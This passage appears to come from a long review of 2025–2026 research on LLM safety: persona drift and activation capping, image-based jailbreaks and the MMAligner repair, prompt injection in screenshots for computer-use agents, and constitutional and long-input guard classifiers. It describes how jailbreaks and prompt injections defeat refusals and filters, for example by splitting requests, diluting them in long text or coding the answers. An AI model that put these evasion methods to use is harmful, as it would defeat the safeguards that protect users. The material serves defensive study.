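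$$v=\bar a_{\text{assistant}}-\bar a_{\text{roles}},$$

which they call the Assistant Axis. The position of any later reply is the projection $\langle h,v\rangle$ of its activations $h$ onto $v$, and a high value means that the model is close to its usual character.

In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most from each other was similar to the one found by subtraction, so that direction is not just an artefact of the subtraction. The ordinary assistant lay near one end, and pushing the activations towards that end also made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character.

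To observe drift, the group had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns on four subjects, with 100 conversations on each. In coding and writing conversations, the models stayed within the assistant's normal range. They moved well away from it when a user was working through emotional problems or pressing them about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, regardless of which of three other models played the user. None of the simulated users was attempting a jailbreak. The coding conversations had the same 15-turn limit, so the number of turns alone does not explain the drift.

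The content of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position, although that message itself depends on how the conversation has gone. In one test, after a jailbreak had made Qwen play a criminal, several ordinary requests for explanations brought its activations back to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, having consistently answered earlier ones. Such recovery could be one reason why not all the long conversations in Salmani and Lewis's study ended in compliance.

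Distance from the assistant character made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. The group had a model play a role in one turn and asked it a harmful question in the next. The model's distance from the assistant character after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The particular role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers.

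The group then limited the drift with a method called activation capping. They chose a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection and changed the activations only when the projection fell below it:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min\big(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0\big).$$

If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds $2v$, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is already above 5, nothing changes. Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, though the reduction is roughly 50 per cent in Anthropic's summary. Scores did not fall on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

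Capping may still weaken the model's abilities, despite those scores. The group tried many combinations of layers and limits and reported the best, which it chose partly by its scores on the same tests. None of the four tests measures fiction or role-play, the abilities that a cap of this kind seems most likely to restrict. These jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time without capping, so after a 60 per cent reduction they would still work about a quarter to a third of the time.

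There is less evidence on capping in long conversations, because its main test used jailbreaks that set up a role in advance. The researchers also replayed a handful of longer conversations with capping. In one of the originals, Llama had presented itself as a distressed user's special companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. The simulated user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replay can't show how a person would have responded to the better answers.

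None of the three models was among the strongest available, and none used step-by-step reasoning in the tests. Capping also requires changing a model's activations as it runs, and the group left open how to use it in real products.

### Reminders, rerouting and summaries

Anthropic's simplest response is to repeat the instructions. Its published system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own apps, describes a "long_conversation_reminder" that Anthropic adds to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations.

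There is some reason to expect this to work. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and others, who found that a character set by the system prompt fades within a few turns as the model pays less attention to that prompt. A refusal example also worked best against many-shot jailbreaking when it was placed at the end of the prompt. However, Anthropic does not seem to have published any measurement of the reminder itself. The reminder's position also has a drawback, because users can add text there and claim it comes from Anthropic. The system prompt therefore tells Claude to treat such text with caution when it encourages Claude to go against its values, and says that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions.

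The reminder can also affect people who were in no danger. In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald argues that it turned Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic partway through a conversation and damaged users' trust. This is one writer's opinion, without measurements, but it is plausible because an instruction to be vigilant that is triggered by a conversation's length will reach many harmless conversations.

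ChatGPT has a different kind of reminder, which suggests that the user take a break during a very long session. In 2025, OpenAI also announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because its tests showed that such models follow safety rules more consistently and resist hostile prompts better. By late October it was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. It estimated that answers that fell short of its rules on suicide and self-harm had become 65 per cent less common in actual use, but that figure combines the effects of rerouting, the improved model and other new safeguards, so the effect of rerouting alone is unknown.

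Starting a new chat clears the accumulated conversation, but it also removes the warning signs. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries in 2026. These are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, kept for a limited time, that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In tests that spread the risk over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others, though OpenAI again did not give the starting rates. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors about people in a vulnerable state. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

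Anthropic has given some Claude models the ability to end a conversation when a user persists with harmful requests or abuse after several attempts to redirect the conversation. That would cut short many of the conversations that Salmani and Lewis simulated. Anthropic tells Claude not to end a conversation when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so those conversations depend on the other safeguards.

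## 2025–2026: why images still draw fewer refusals than text

OpenAI trained GPT-4V on harmful pictures before releasing it in 2023, and Zong and colleagues soon showed that 2,000 pictures could teach an open model to refuse them. But models in 2026 still refuse a harmful request less often when part of it comes as a picture. The size of the gap depends on the model and on how the request is split between the picture and the text.

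### The size of the gap

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared text with images, using the 972 plainly harmful questions they had kept from *MM-SafetyBench*. Each question exists as typed text and as a picture with a typed sentence that refers to it. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of four open and two closed models refused.

| Model | Typed question | Question with a picture |
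|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 |

Every model's refusal rate fell by 22 to 41 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two recent commercial models, each refused nearly a third less often. Both are smaller, cheaper models, so the figures may not hold for their developers' strongest ones.

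The near-zero refusal rates for the two LLaVA models are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues later tested a repair on 772 of the same questions, the unrepaired LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4 per cent of them and LLaVA-NeXT 29.2 per cent. LLaVA-1.5 had refused only six of the 972 questions in the earlier test, so the two tests must have counted refusals differently or used different versions of the pictures. On the later count, LLaVA-NeXT has almost no gap between images and text.

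Replies that are not refusals are also not always harmful, since some are vague, cautious or critical. In that later test, Qwen2.5-VL refused only 36.5 per cent of the questions, but a version of Llama Guard that reads images labelled 86.0 per cent of its replies harmless.

Tan, Hu and Lee (2026), in *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that requests written across an image were an exception. They gave 20 models 200 harmful requests, both typed and in this form. On most of the models, including all six commercial ones, the image version produced fewer harmful answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 25.0 per cent of the typed requests and to at most 4.0 per cent of those in an image. In Gong and colleagues' 2023 tests, moving the text into an image had nearly doubled the success rate, so developers seem to have largely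 dealt with this method.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B. The two models refused far less often with the pictures from *MM-SafetyBench*, but they did not give harmful answers more often when the whole request was written in a picture. The most likely reason is that *MM-SafetyBench* splits each request between a picture and a typed sentence, which the model has to combine. Models also had trouble refusing requests that they had to piece together from a long text. The comparison is loose, because one study counted refusals and the other counted harmful answers.

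The gap also varies between models. In May 2026, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* that encoded requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 40.9 per cent of the time as images and 10.7 per cent as text, counting the best of five tries. The difference was small or absent on several other models.

### Recognition without refusal

A model that doesn't refuse may have misunderstood the picture, like the models in 2023 that were safe only because they read pictures badly. If the model understood the request and answered it, the problem is its refusal behavior, and better vision would not help.

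Zhang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart. They first used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to check whether the two versions of each harmful question had the same intent, and the models classified 97 and 98 per cent of the pairs as matching. They then used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the answers that the four open models had given instead of refusing. At least part of the request was addressed in 83 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's answers, 94 per cent of LLaVA-NeXT's, 98 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's and 95 per cent of Llama 3.2 Vision's. Between 1 and 16 per cent of each model's answers were off the subject.

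That makes misreading an unlikely main cause, though the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. LLaVA-NeXT's figures are all exact multiples of one sixteenth, so the check probably covered only a small sample of the 933 questions it had failed to refuse. Of its answers, 69 per cent addressed the request only partly. GPT-5.4-mini was the only judge, and the check did not include the two closed models.

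An on-topic answer does not prove that the model recognised the request as harmful. In the long-prompt experiments, GPT-oss-20b often assembled a harmful request correctly without identifying it as harmful. A vision-language model could likewise read a picture correctly and still treat the request in it as an ordinary question.

### Which part of the picture matters

Published attacks change several features of a picture at once, and researchers have credited the attacks' success to different ones, such as crowded layouts or scenes that match the request. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues at New York University tried to separate these features in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*. They kept the harmful instruction the same, changed only the picture, and measured each picture's fine detail, file size and similarity to the question before giving it to any model. Their main tests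 used 313 harmful prompts on five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

As in 2023, adding a picture was not enough by itself to get around the safety training of most models. GPT-4o, for example, answered 1.3 per cent of the prompts when they came with no picture, none when they came with a harmless unrelated picture, and 28.4 per cent when they came with a picture from a published attack.

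Crowding the image made no measurable difference. When the group increased the number of distinct background images from one to nine and held everything else constant, the attack's success rate went from 46.0 to 45.4 per cent on Gemma and from 18.5 to 22.0 per cent on Qwen, a rise small enough to be chance. An earlier version of the experiment had shown a rise of 46 points on Gemma, but the group noticed that the words of the request were missing from the simplest pictures and visible in the busier ones, which made the comparison invalid.

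The clearest result is still from Qwen3-VL-8B, where swapping the generated harmful scenes between questions lowered the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Most of the swapped scenes came from a different category of harm, so the group repeated the swap within categories, and the rate still fell by 8.9 points.

A related scene may make a model more willing to answer, or an unrelated harmful scene may make it less willing. A little evidence supports the second explanation. In a single run, Qwen answered 29 per cent of the prompts with matching harmful scenes, 24 per cent with unrelated ordinary photographs and 17 per cent with unrelated harmful scenes. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that an unrelated harmful scene lowers compliance, perhaps because it triggers refusals that the question itself does not. However, photographs and generated scenes differ in other ways, and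 Gemma showed the opposite pattern, answering 41 per cent with the photographs and 60 per cent with the unrelated harmful scenes. Testing the models with harmless generated scenes would help to settle the question, but the group had not yet done so.

Incidental details of a picture can matter more than the features under study. On Gemma, there was a 19-point gap between otherwise similar pictures with different borders and padding, larger than the whole effect of a matching scene on Qwen. A comparison of only two pictures of different design is therefore weak evidence of what caused the difference between them.

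### False refusals and unreliable judges

Stricter safety training on pictures is useful only if models can still answer harmless questions about them. Tan and colleagues tested models with short comic strips whose last panel contained a request. Every model received both harmful requests and harmless ones on equally sensitive subjects.

The comics drew many more harmful answers than plain typed requests did. For at least 90 per cent of the harmful requests, each of the three Gemini models tested gave a harmful answer to at least one version of the request. The three GPT-5 models did so for 18.5 to 39.0 per cent. The pictures were only partly responsible. When the group told the same stories in text, the success rate was often nearly as high, and on some models higher. Tan and colleagues conclude that the attack works mainly by inviting the model to continue a story, as many-shot jailbreaking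 does with a run of invented exchanges.

Two existing defences, AdaShield and Attack-as-Defense, reduced the harmful answers but also made models refuse harmless requests. AdaShield puts a safety warning in the prompt, much like the one Liu, Zhu and colleagues tried in 2023. With either defence, false refusals rose by more than 80 percentage points on five open models. These rates count a request as refused if the model refused any of its comic versions, so they are higher than the rate for a single comic. Several smaller models refused a comic about how to introduce oneself. The Gemini models still gave many harmful answers with the defences in place. Asking a model to review its own answer and rewrite it if necessary caused few false refusals but also prevented little harm.

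Tan and colleagues then checked the automatic judges that nearly all of these studies depend on. Two people labelled each of 2,869 answers, and a third settled disagreements. The judges, voting by majority, did reasonably well on answers to harmful requests, wrongly flagging 10.0 per cent of the harmless answers and missing 18.3 per cent of the harmful ones. They did worse on answers to harmless requests about sensitive subjects, wrongly flagging 23.4 per cent and missing 42.2 per cent.

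Harmful answers to harmless requests are rare, so most of the automatic judges' flags were false alarms. People rated 45 of 1,435 answers to these requests harmful, while the automatic judges flagged 352. If the judges missed 42.2 per cent of the 45, they caught about 26, so only about one flag in fourteen was correct. Such a test can make a model that answers sensitive questions properly look dangerous, and a developer who trained the model on the test's results would teach it to refuse more often.

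On harmful requests the errors may have the opposite effect and hide part of the gap between text and images. If $p$ is the true share of harmful answers, a judge with the error rates above reports

$$m = 0.817\,p + 0.100\,(1-p) = 0.100 + 0.717\,p,$$

so a true difference of 40 points between two conditions would appear as about 29. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, which nobody has shown. The formula also can't hold where a model refuses almost everything, because the judges in this study often reported rates below 5 per cent. Refusals are probably much easier to grade than partial answers.

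### How a picture keeps a request from triggering refusal

Researchers had already found that adding a picture changes a model's internal activations and that refusals fall along with the change. This correlation did not show whether the model loses its ability to refuse when a picture is present or keeps the ability but doesn't use it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by altering the activations directly.

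The vector that a language model computes for the last token at a given layer can serve as a summary of the whole input. The group collected these summaries for harmless typed requests and for harmful typed requests that the model had refused. They picked the layer at which the two groups differed most and computed the direction from the average of one to the average of the other:

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{refused}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}.$$

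The further an input lies along $\hat d$, the more it resembles the requests that the model refuses.

The group next measured how far along $\hat d$ an input must lie before the model refuses it. They took 20 harmless requests, added increasing amounts of $\hat d$ to their summaries while the model was running, and noted the amount at which it began to refuse. They call the median of these amounts, $\tau$, the refusal boundary. They measured it separately for typed requests and for requests with pictures, because the two needed different amounts.

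The refusal mechanism still worked on picture requests. If pictures had disabled it, pushing these requests along $\hat d$ should have had no effect, but when the group pushed 50 harmless ones by $\tau$, the models refused 68 to 92 per cent of them. The models refused 0 to 8 per cent after an equal push in the opposite direction and 0 to 18 per cent after one in an unrelated direction, so the refusals did not come merely from disturbing the model.

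The last measurement was the share of harmful requests that already lay beyond the boundary without any push, shown here in per cent.

| Model | Typed requests | Requests with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 31.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 91.6 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 89.0 | 51.9 |

These shares roughly match the models' refusal rates. In this account, a model refuses any request beyond the boundary, with or without a picture, but adding a picture keeps many harmful requests from crossing it, so they stay close to the harmless ones.

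This is stronger evidence than the plots that Gong and colleagues drew in 2023, because the group changed the activations and observed the result. But it does not fully support the group's conclusion that the safety mechanism remains intact. To refuse, a model must at least place a harmful request in the right region and decline requests that fall there. The experiment shows that declining still works. Placing the request fails, and that step is arguably as much a part of safety training as the refusal itself. The result also does not explain why pictures have this effect. Mismatched generalisation is a plausible explanation, since these models learned to sort harmful requests from harmless ones mostly on typed words.

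### Moving the activations back

If harmful picture requests stop short of the boundary, a developer can train the model to move them across it. MMAligner, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, does so with 200 pairs of requests. For a picture request $x$ with summary $e(x)$, the signed distance from the boundary is

$$\delta(x)=\langle e(x)-\mu_{\text{pictures}},\,\hat d\,\rangle-\tau,$$

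where $\mu_{\text{pictures}}$ is the average summary of harmless requests with pictures. A negative $\delta$ means that the request falls short and the model will probably answer it. For harmful requests, the training loss has two parts:

$$L=\lambda_1\log\!\big(1+e^{-\delta}\big)+\lambda_2\,\max(0,\delta)^2.$$

The first part is large when a harmful request falls short of the boundary and shrinks as the request moves past it. The second part grows when the request goes too far past the boundary. The group found that going too far could damage the model's ability to write sensible text. With both weights set to 1, the loss is about 6 for a request at $\delta=-6$, 0.7 for one on the boundary, and 9 for one at $\delta=3$. The loss is lowest just beyond the boundary, at $\delta \approx 0.2$, so training moves harmful requests toward that point.

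Training alternates between this loss and another that penalises any change in the summaries of harmless picture requests. It uses LoRA and adds no computation when the model answers a question. Other methods that try to undo the effect of pictures, such as CMRM and ShiftDC, correct the activations every time the model runs.

On 772 questions not used in training, MMAligner raised the average refusal rate of the four open models from 38.1 to 99.8 per cent. Ordinary safety fine-tuning on the same 200 examples reached 67.3 per cent, AdaShield's warning 73.6 per cent, and the run-time corrections 56 to 63 per cent. The models repaired with MMAligner also refused nearly all the harmful pictures in VLGuard's test set and 98.5 per cent of a set of published picture jailbreaks, although MMAligner had trained on neither.

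MMAligner lowered average scores by about 1.1 per cent on MMBench and 1.6 per cent on MMStar, two tests of general ability with pictures, whereas the run-time corrections lowered MMBench scores by 21 to 32 per cent. One competing method, which adds examples of refusing harmless questions to the training data, matched MMAligner's refusal rates but also refused many ordinary questions, a fault that only the general tests revealed.

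Those tests probably can't detect a milder form of the same problem, because they use ordinary questions about pictures, while false refusals mostly affect harmless questions that look alarming, such as those Tan and colleagues used. There is some reason to expect false refusals here. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 41.6 per cent of the harmful questions when they were typed, but after the repair it refused all of those that came with pictures. So besides restoring the refusals the model already had for text, the training taught it to refuse questions it had been willing to answer even when they were typed, and some of this new caution may extend to harmless questions.

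The group also attacked the repaired models with full knowledge of the method. Images computed to pull a request back across the boundary succeeded in at most 5 per cent of cases. That is encouraging, but the search was short and allowed only small pixel changes. The percentages are also all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per model. Editing the activations directly, which requires control of the running model, succeeded in up to 30 per cent of cases. The repair covers only harm that could be expressed in words, not pictures that are harmful in themselves. Nobody has published a test of it on a model much larger than Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 11 billion parameters.

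### Instructions planted in screenshots

Screenshots and scanned documents are harder to check because most of what they contain is harmless. *COMIC* (Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harmful part may be a single line in a corner, while the typed request asks only for a translation or summary. A check of the whole image and request together then detects little harm, because the harm appears only when the model applies the request to that line. This resembles the dilution of harmful text in long prompts.

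Such a line can also be a prompt injection, especially against models that operate a computer for someone, because they work largely from screenshots. The most detailed measurements of these attacks come from Anthropic, whose *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended reasoning, 2.25 per cent of the attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 and 12.0 per cent against its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Extra safeguards lowered these rates to 1.46 and 6.21 per cent. Attacks on a web browser, which reached the model through screenshots or the text of the page, succeeded 0.93 per cent of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29.7 per cent against Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, so capability alone evidently does not bring resistance. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against either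 model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a broader public test an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. At least one model has been more vulnerable through screens than through text. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 in February succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time in a graphical interface, while none of 200 attempts succeeded in a coding environment. Even a rate of 1 or 2 per cent matters for an agent that can send email or spend money, because an attacker can plant the same line on thousands of pages.

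## 2025–2026: filters around the model and tests before release

After each repair to a model's training, some long prompts and images still got past its refusals. Developers have therefore added guard classifiers such as Llama Guard, which can block inputs or outputs they label unsafe. Unlike a chat model, a guard classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so it mostly avoids the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. Developers can also retrain it when a new jailbreak appears, without risking the chat model's other abilities.

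Checking the output is especially useful against long prompts. An attacker can put hundreds of invented exchanges before a question, but the harmful answer still has to appear in the reply, and a classifier can check the reply without reading the prompt.

### Meta's and Anthropic's classifiers

Meta released Llama Guard 3 alongside its Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. It is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to label both prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. In Meta's tests it cut violations of the safety rules by 65 per cent on average, but it also made the system refuse more harmless requests.

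Anthropic took on the narrower problem of universal jailbreaks in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). These are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The work focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice would need reliable help with many steps to make one, and a jailbreak that works only now and then can't provide it.

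The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English that permits some content, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbids other content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers to fit each rule, and Anthropic varied them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks. Anthropic also had a model invent new attacks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations, so these classifiers were trained on long inputs from the start, unlike the chat models of 2023. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

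One classifier checks the input and another checks the reply as the model writes it. At every token, the output classifier estimates the probability $p_\tau$ that the complete reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply as soon as any estimate passes a threshold, so what matters at token $t$ is the highest estimate so far:

$$\hat p_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\,p_\tau.$$

Training directly on this maximum is unstable because the classifier learns from only one token in each example. The group began by training on every token's estimate and gradually moved to the maximum.

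Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful methods. The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to contain the expected terms.

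The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers, for chemical weapons only, with more examples of permitted content. These cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks, some using methods absent from the training data, from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, more noticeably on questions about chemistry, and the computation required rose by 23.7 per cent.

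### Reading the question and the answer together

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two weaknesses in that design. An attacker could scatter fragments of a harmful request through a long harmless text, such as program code, and have the model reassemble it. Models had failed in much the same way in the tests that split requests across long texts from books. An attacker could also have the model write its answer in a code, or with harmless names for dangerous substances, so that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag it.

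Such tricks also make the model less competent. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent, and another to 49.0 per cent. Because the drop varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the reply in the context of that prompt. It worked better than the two separate classifiers but used 50 per cent more compute. They reduced this by screening every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sending only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Since the first classifier doesn't refuse anything, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

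In the final version, the cheap classifier is a linear probe, which uses the activations that the chat model has already computed. At token $t$ it calculates a score

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all the model's layers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that for Gemma 3 27B this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a small separate model.

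Training the probe is awkward because the labels apply to entire exchanges, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Most of a harmful exchange may be innocent, and a probe that learned to call every part of it harmful would raise constant false alarms. The group therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weighted each position's error by

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

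where $\tau$ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau=1$, a position that scores 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one that scores −4. The innocent opening of a harmful exchange then hardly counts, but a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. This should also suit long inputs, since a short harmful stretch isn't averaged away by the text around it.

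The table compares the four designs. A serious flaw is an attack that got answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight target questions.

| Design | Serious flaws per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused (%) | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.019 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.009 | 0.038 | 150 |
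| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 0.009 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.005 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. If the first design added the 23.7 per cent that Anthropic reported in 2025, the last one would add less than 1 per cent. The fall in refusals is smaller than the comparison with the 2025 figure suggests, because the group's own version of the old design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

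The evidence for a gain in robustness rests on very few flaws. Attackers found 13 serious flaws in the first design in 695,000 attempts and one in the last design in 198,000. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The results don't show whether the last design is more robust than the two before it. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the last two designs, but expert testers outside the programme found some for the earlier of the two, with much effort and automated tools.

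The classifiers protect against a few extreme dangers, so they don't cover jailbreaks that produce fraud or harassment. There is also little evidence about how they handle the long prompts and images that got around the chat models' safety training. Some participants in the 2025 programme hid text in images, and none of their reports amounted to a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues' main results don't include images. OpenAI's filters do cover some images. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety model for its image-making tool and a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

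The group also tested the probe only on exchanges of 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of a million-token window. A classifier that reads the prompt together with the answer can catch coded replies more easily, but unlike one that reads only the output, it must handle prompts of any length.

### Unsafe text lost in harmless text

Most guard classifiers are themselves language models, trained almost entirely on short text. Chen and colleagues' *LongGuard* study (August 2026) tested how well these classifiers work on longer inputs. The researchers removed any Wikipedia text that a classifier flagged as unsafe, then used the rest to surround safe and unsafe passages from 17 public benchmarks. The resulting inputs were 256 to 32,768 words long.

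The study tested 13 models, two of them with both strict and loose settings, for a total of 15 classifiers. On average, the classifiers detected 76 per cent of the unsafe passages at 256 words and 25 per cent at 32,768. The table shows the detection rates for some of them.

| Classifier | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 68.9 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 50.3 |
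| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The classifiers' accuracy on safe passages fell by only 1.3 points on average, so most of them became more likely to answer "safe" as the input grew. An operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the problem. At the greatest length, the researchers could not interpret between 6.5 and 39.7 per cent of the verdicts from each of four classifiers, and counted these as errors.

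To separate the effects of length and dilution, the group made a second set of inputs with the same lengths as the first, but filled entirely with copies of the unsafe passage. Detection fell from 85 per cent at 256 words to 68 per cent at 32,768, a much smaller drop than the 51 points with harmless filler. Because the lengths matched, length alone can't explain the difference. Dilution seems to account for about two thirds of the loss with harmless filler, and the rest probably comes from effects of length itself, such as limits on how much text a model can process.

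That division is approximate, because repeating a passage removes the dilution but also gives the classifier many chances to detect the same harm. A second comparison supports the conclusion, though. The classifiers detected the unsafe passage 73.7 per cent of the time when it made up at least half of a prompt, and 31.7 per cent of the time when it made up less than half a per cent. Detection also fell when the filler was real conversations, program code or Chinese text.

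Classifiers also detected the passage more often at the beginning or end of a prompt than in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and by 31 points at 16,384. Detection was 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on the same subject as the passage than when it was random. In Lu and colleagues' tests, related filler had the opposite effect on chat models, perhaps because a relevant document makes a request look like ordinary work to them, while it only gives a classifier more text on a suspicious subject.

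### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause inside six of the classifiers. A classifier gives its verdict at the last token of its input, by comparing a score for "unsafe" with a score for "safe":

$$\text{margin}=\ell(\text{unsafe})-\ell(\text{safe}).$$

If the margin is positive, the verdict is "unsafe". The group measured the last token's attention to the unsafe passage, averaged over all the attention heads. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, this attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level, the margin shrank, and detection fell. When copies of the passage filled the input, attention to unsafe text did not fall and the margin showed no general decline.

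The passage's share of the words fell 128-fold, but the attention it received fell much less, so the classifiers were still giving it far more attention than an equal division across the words would. They can pick out harmful text, but not strongly enough.

Across the six models and eight lengths, attention, margin and detection were still correlated, at 0.56 to 0.83, after the group controlled for length. Two interventions give better evidence of cause. When the group let the last token attend only to the unsafe passage and the surrounding template, detection on long inputs rose from 47.8 to 70.2 per cent. When it left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, detection fell to 24.0 per cent, so shortening the input doesn't help unless the harmful part is kept.

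The group also selected the 5 per cent of attention heads that most consistently focused on the unsafe passage and multiplied their attention to it by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads evidently contribute to detection, but the modest gain suggests they are only part of the mechanism.

A filter that is itself a language model can learn from the examples in a prompt, as the chat model does. The classifier YuFeng-XGuard detected only 10.6 per cent of many-shot jailbreaks, because the examples led it to continue their pattern and 88.1 per cent of its replies contained no usable verdict.

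### Checking the input in chunks

If dilution is the main cause, a developer can undo it by splitting the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, checking each one separately, and blocking the input if any chunk looks unsafe. Chen and colleagues first ran the classifier on the whole text and kept any "unsafe" verdict. They then checked chunks whose size depended on the input's length.

This method needed no training and recovered most of the loss. Across all lengths, the six classifiers' average F1 score, which combines how much unsafe text a classifier finds with how often its alarms are right, rose from 64.9 to 82.0. Detection of many-shot jailbreaks rose from 73.6 to 100 per cent. The method also took more computation, processing from 1.44 times the usual number of tokens at 256 words to 2.94 times at 32,768 words.

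False alarms on safe inputs also rose from 17 to 29 per cent, because every extra chunk is another chance for one. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk with probability $f$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ independent chunks is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

With chunks fixed at 256 words, the false alarm rate rose from 14 per cent on a single chunk to 45 per cent on 128 chunks. By this formula, wrongly flagging about one chunk of filler in 280 is enough to produce that rise. Both rates would overstate the false alarms in a product, because many of the safe passages in these benchmarks are hard cases and most of a company's real traffic is not.

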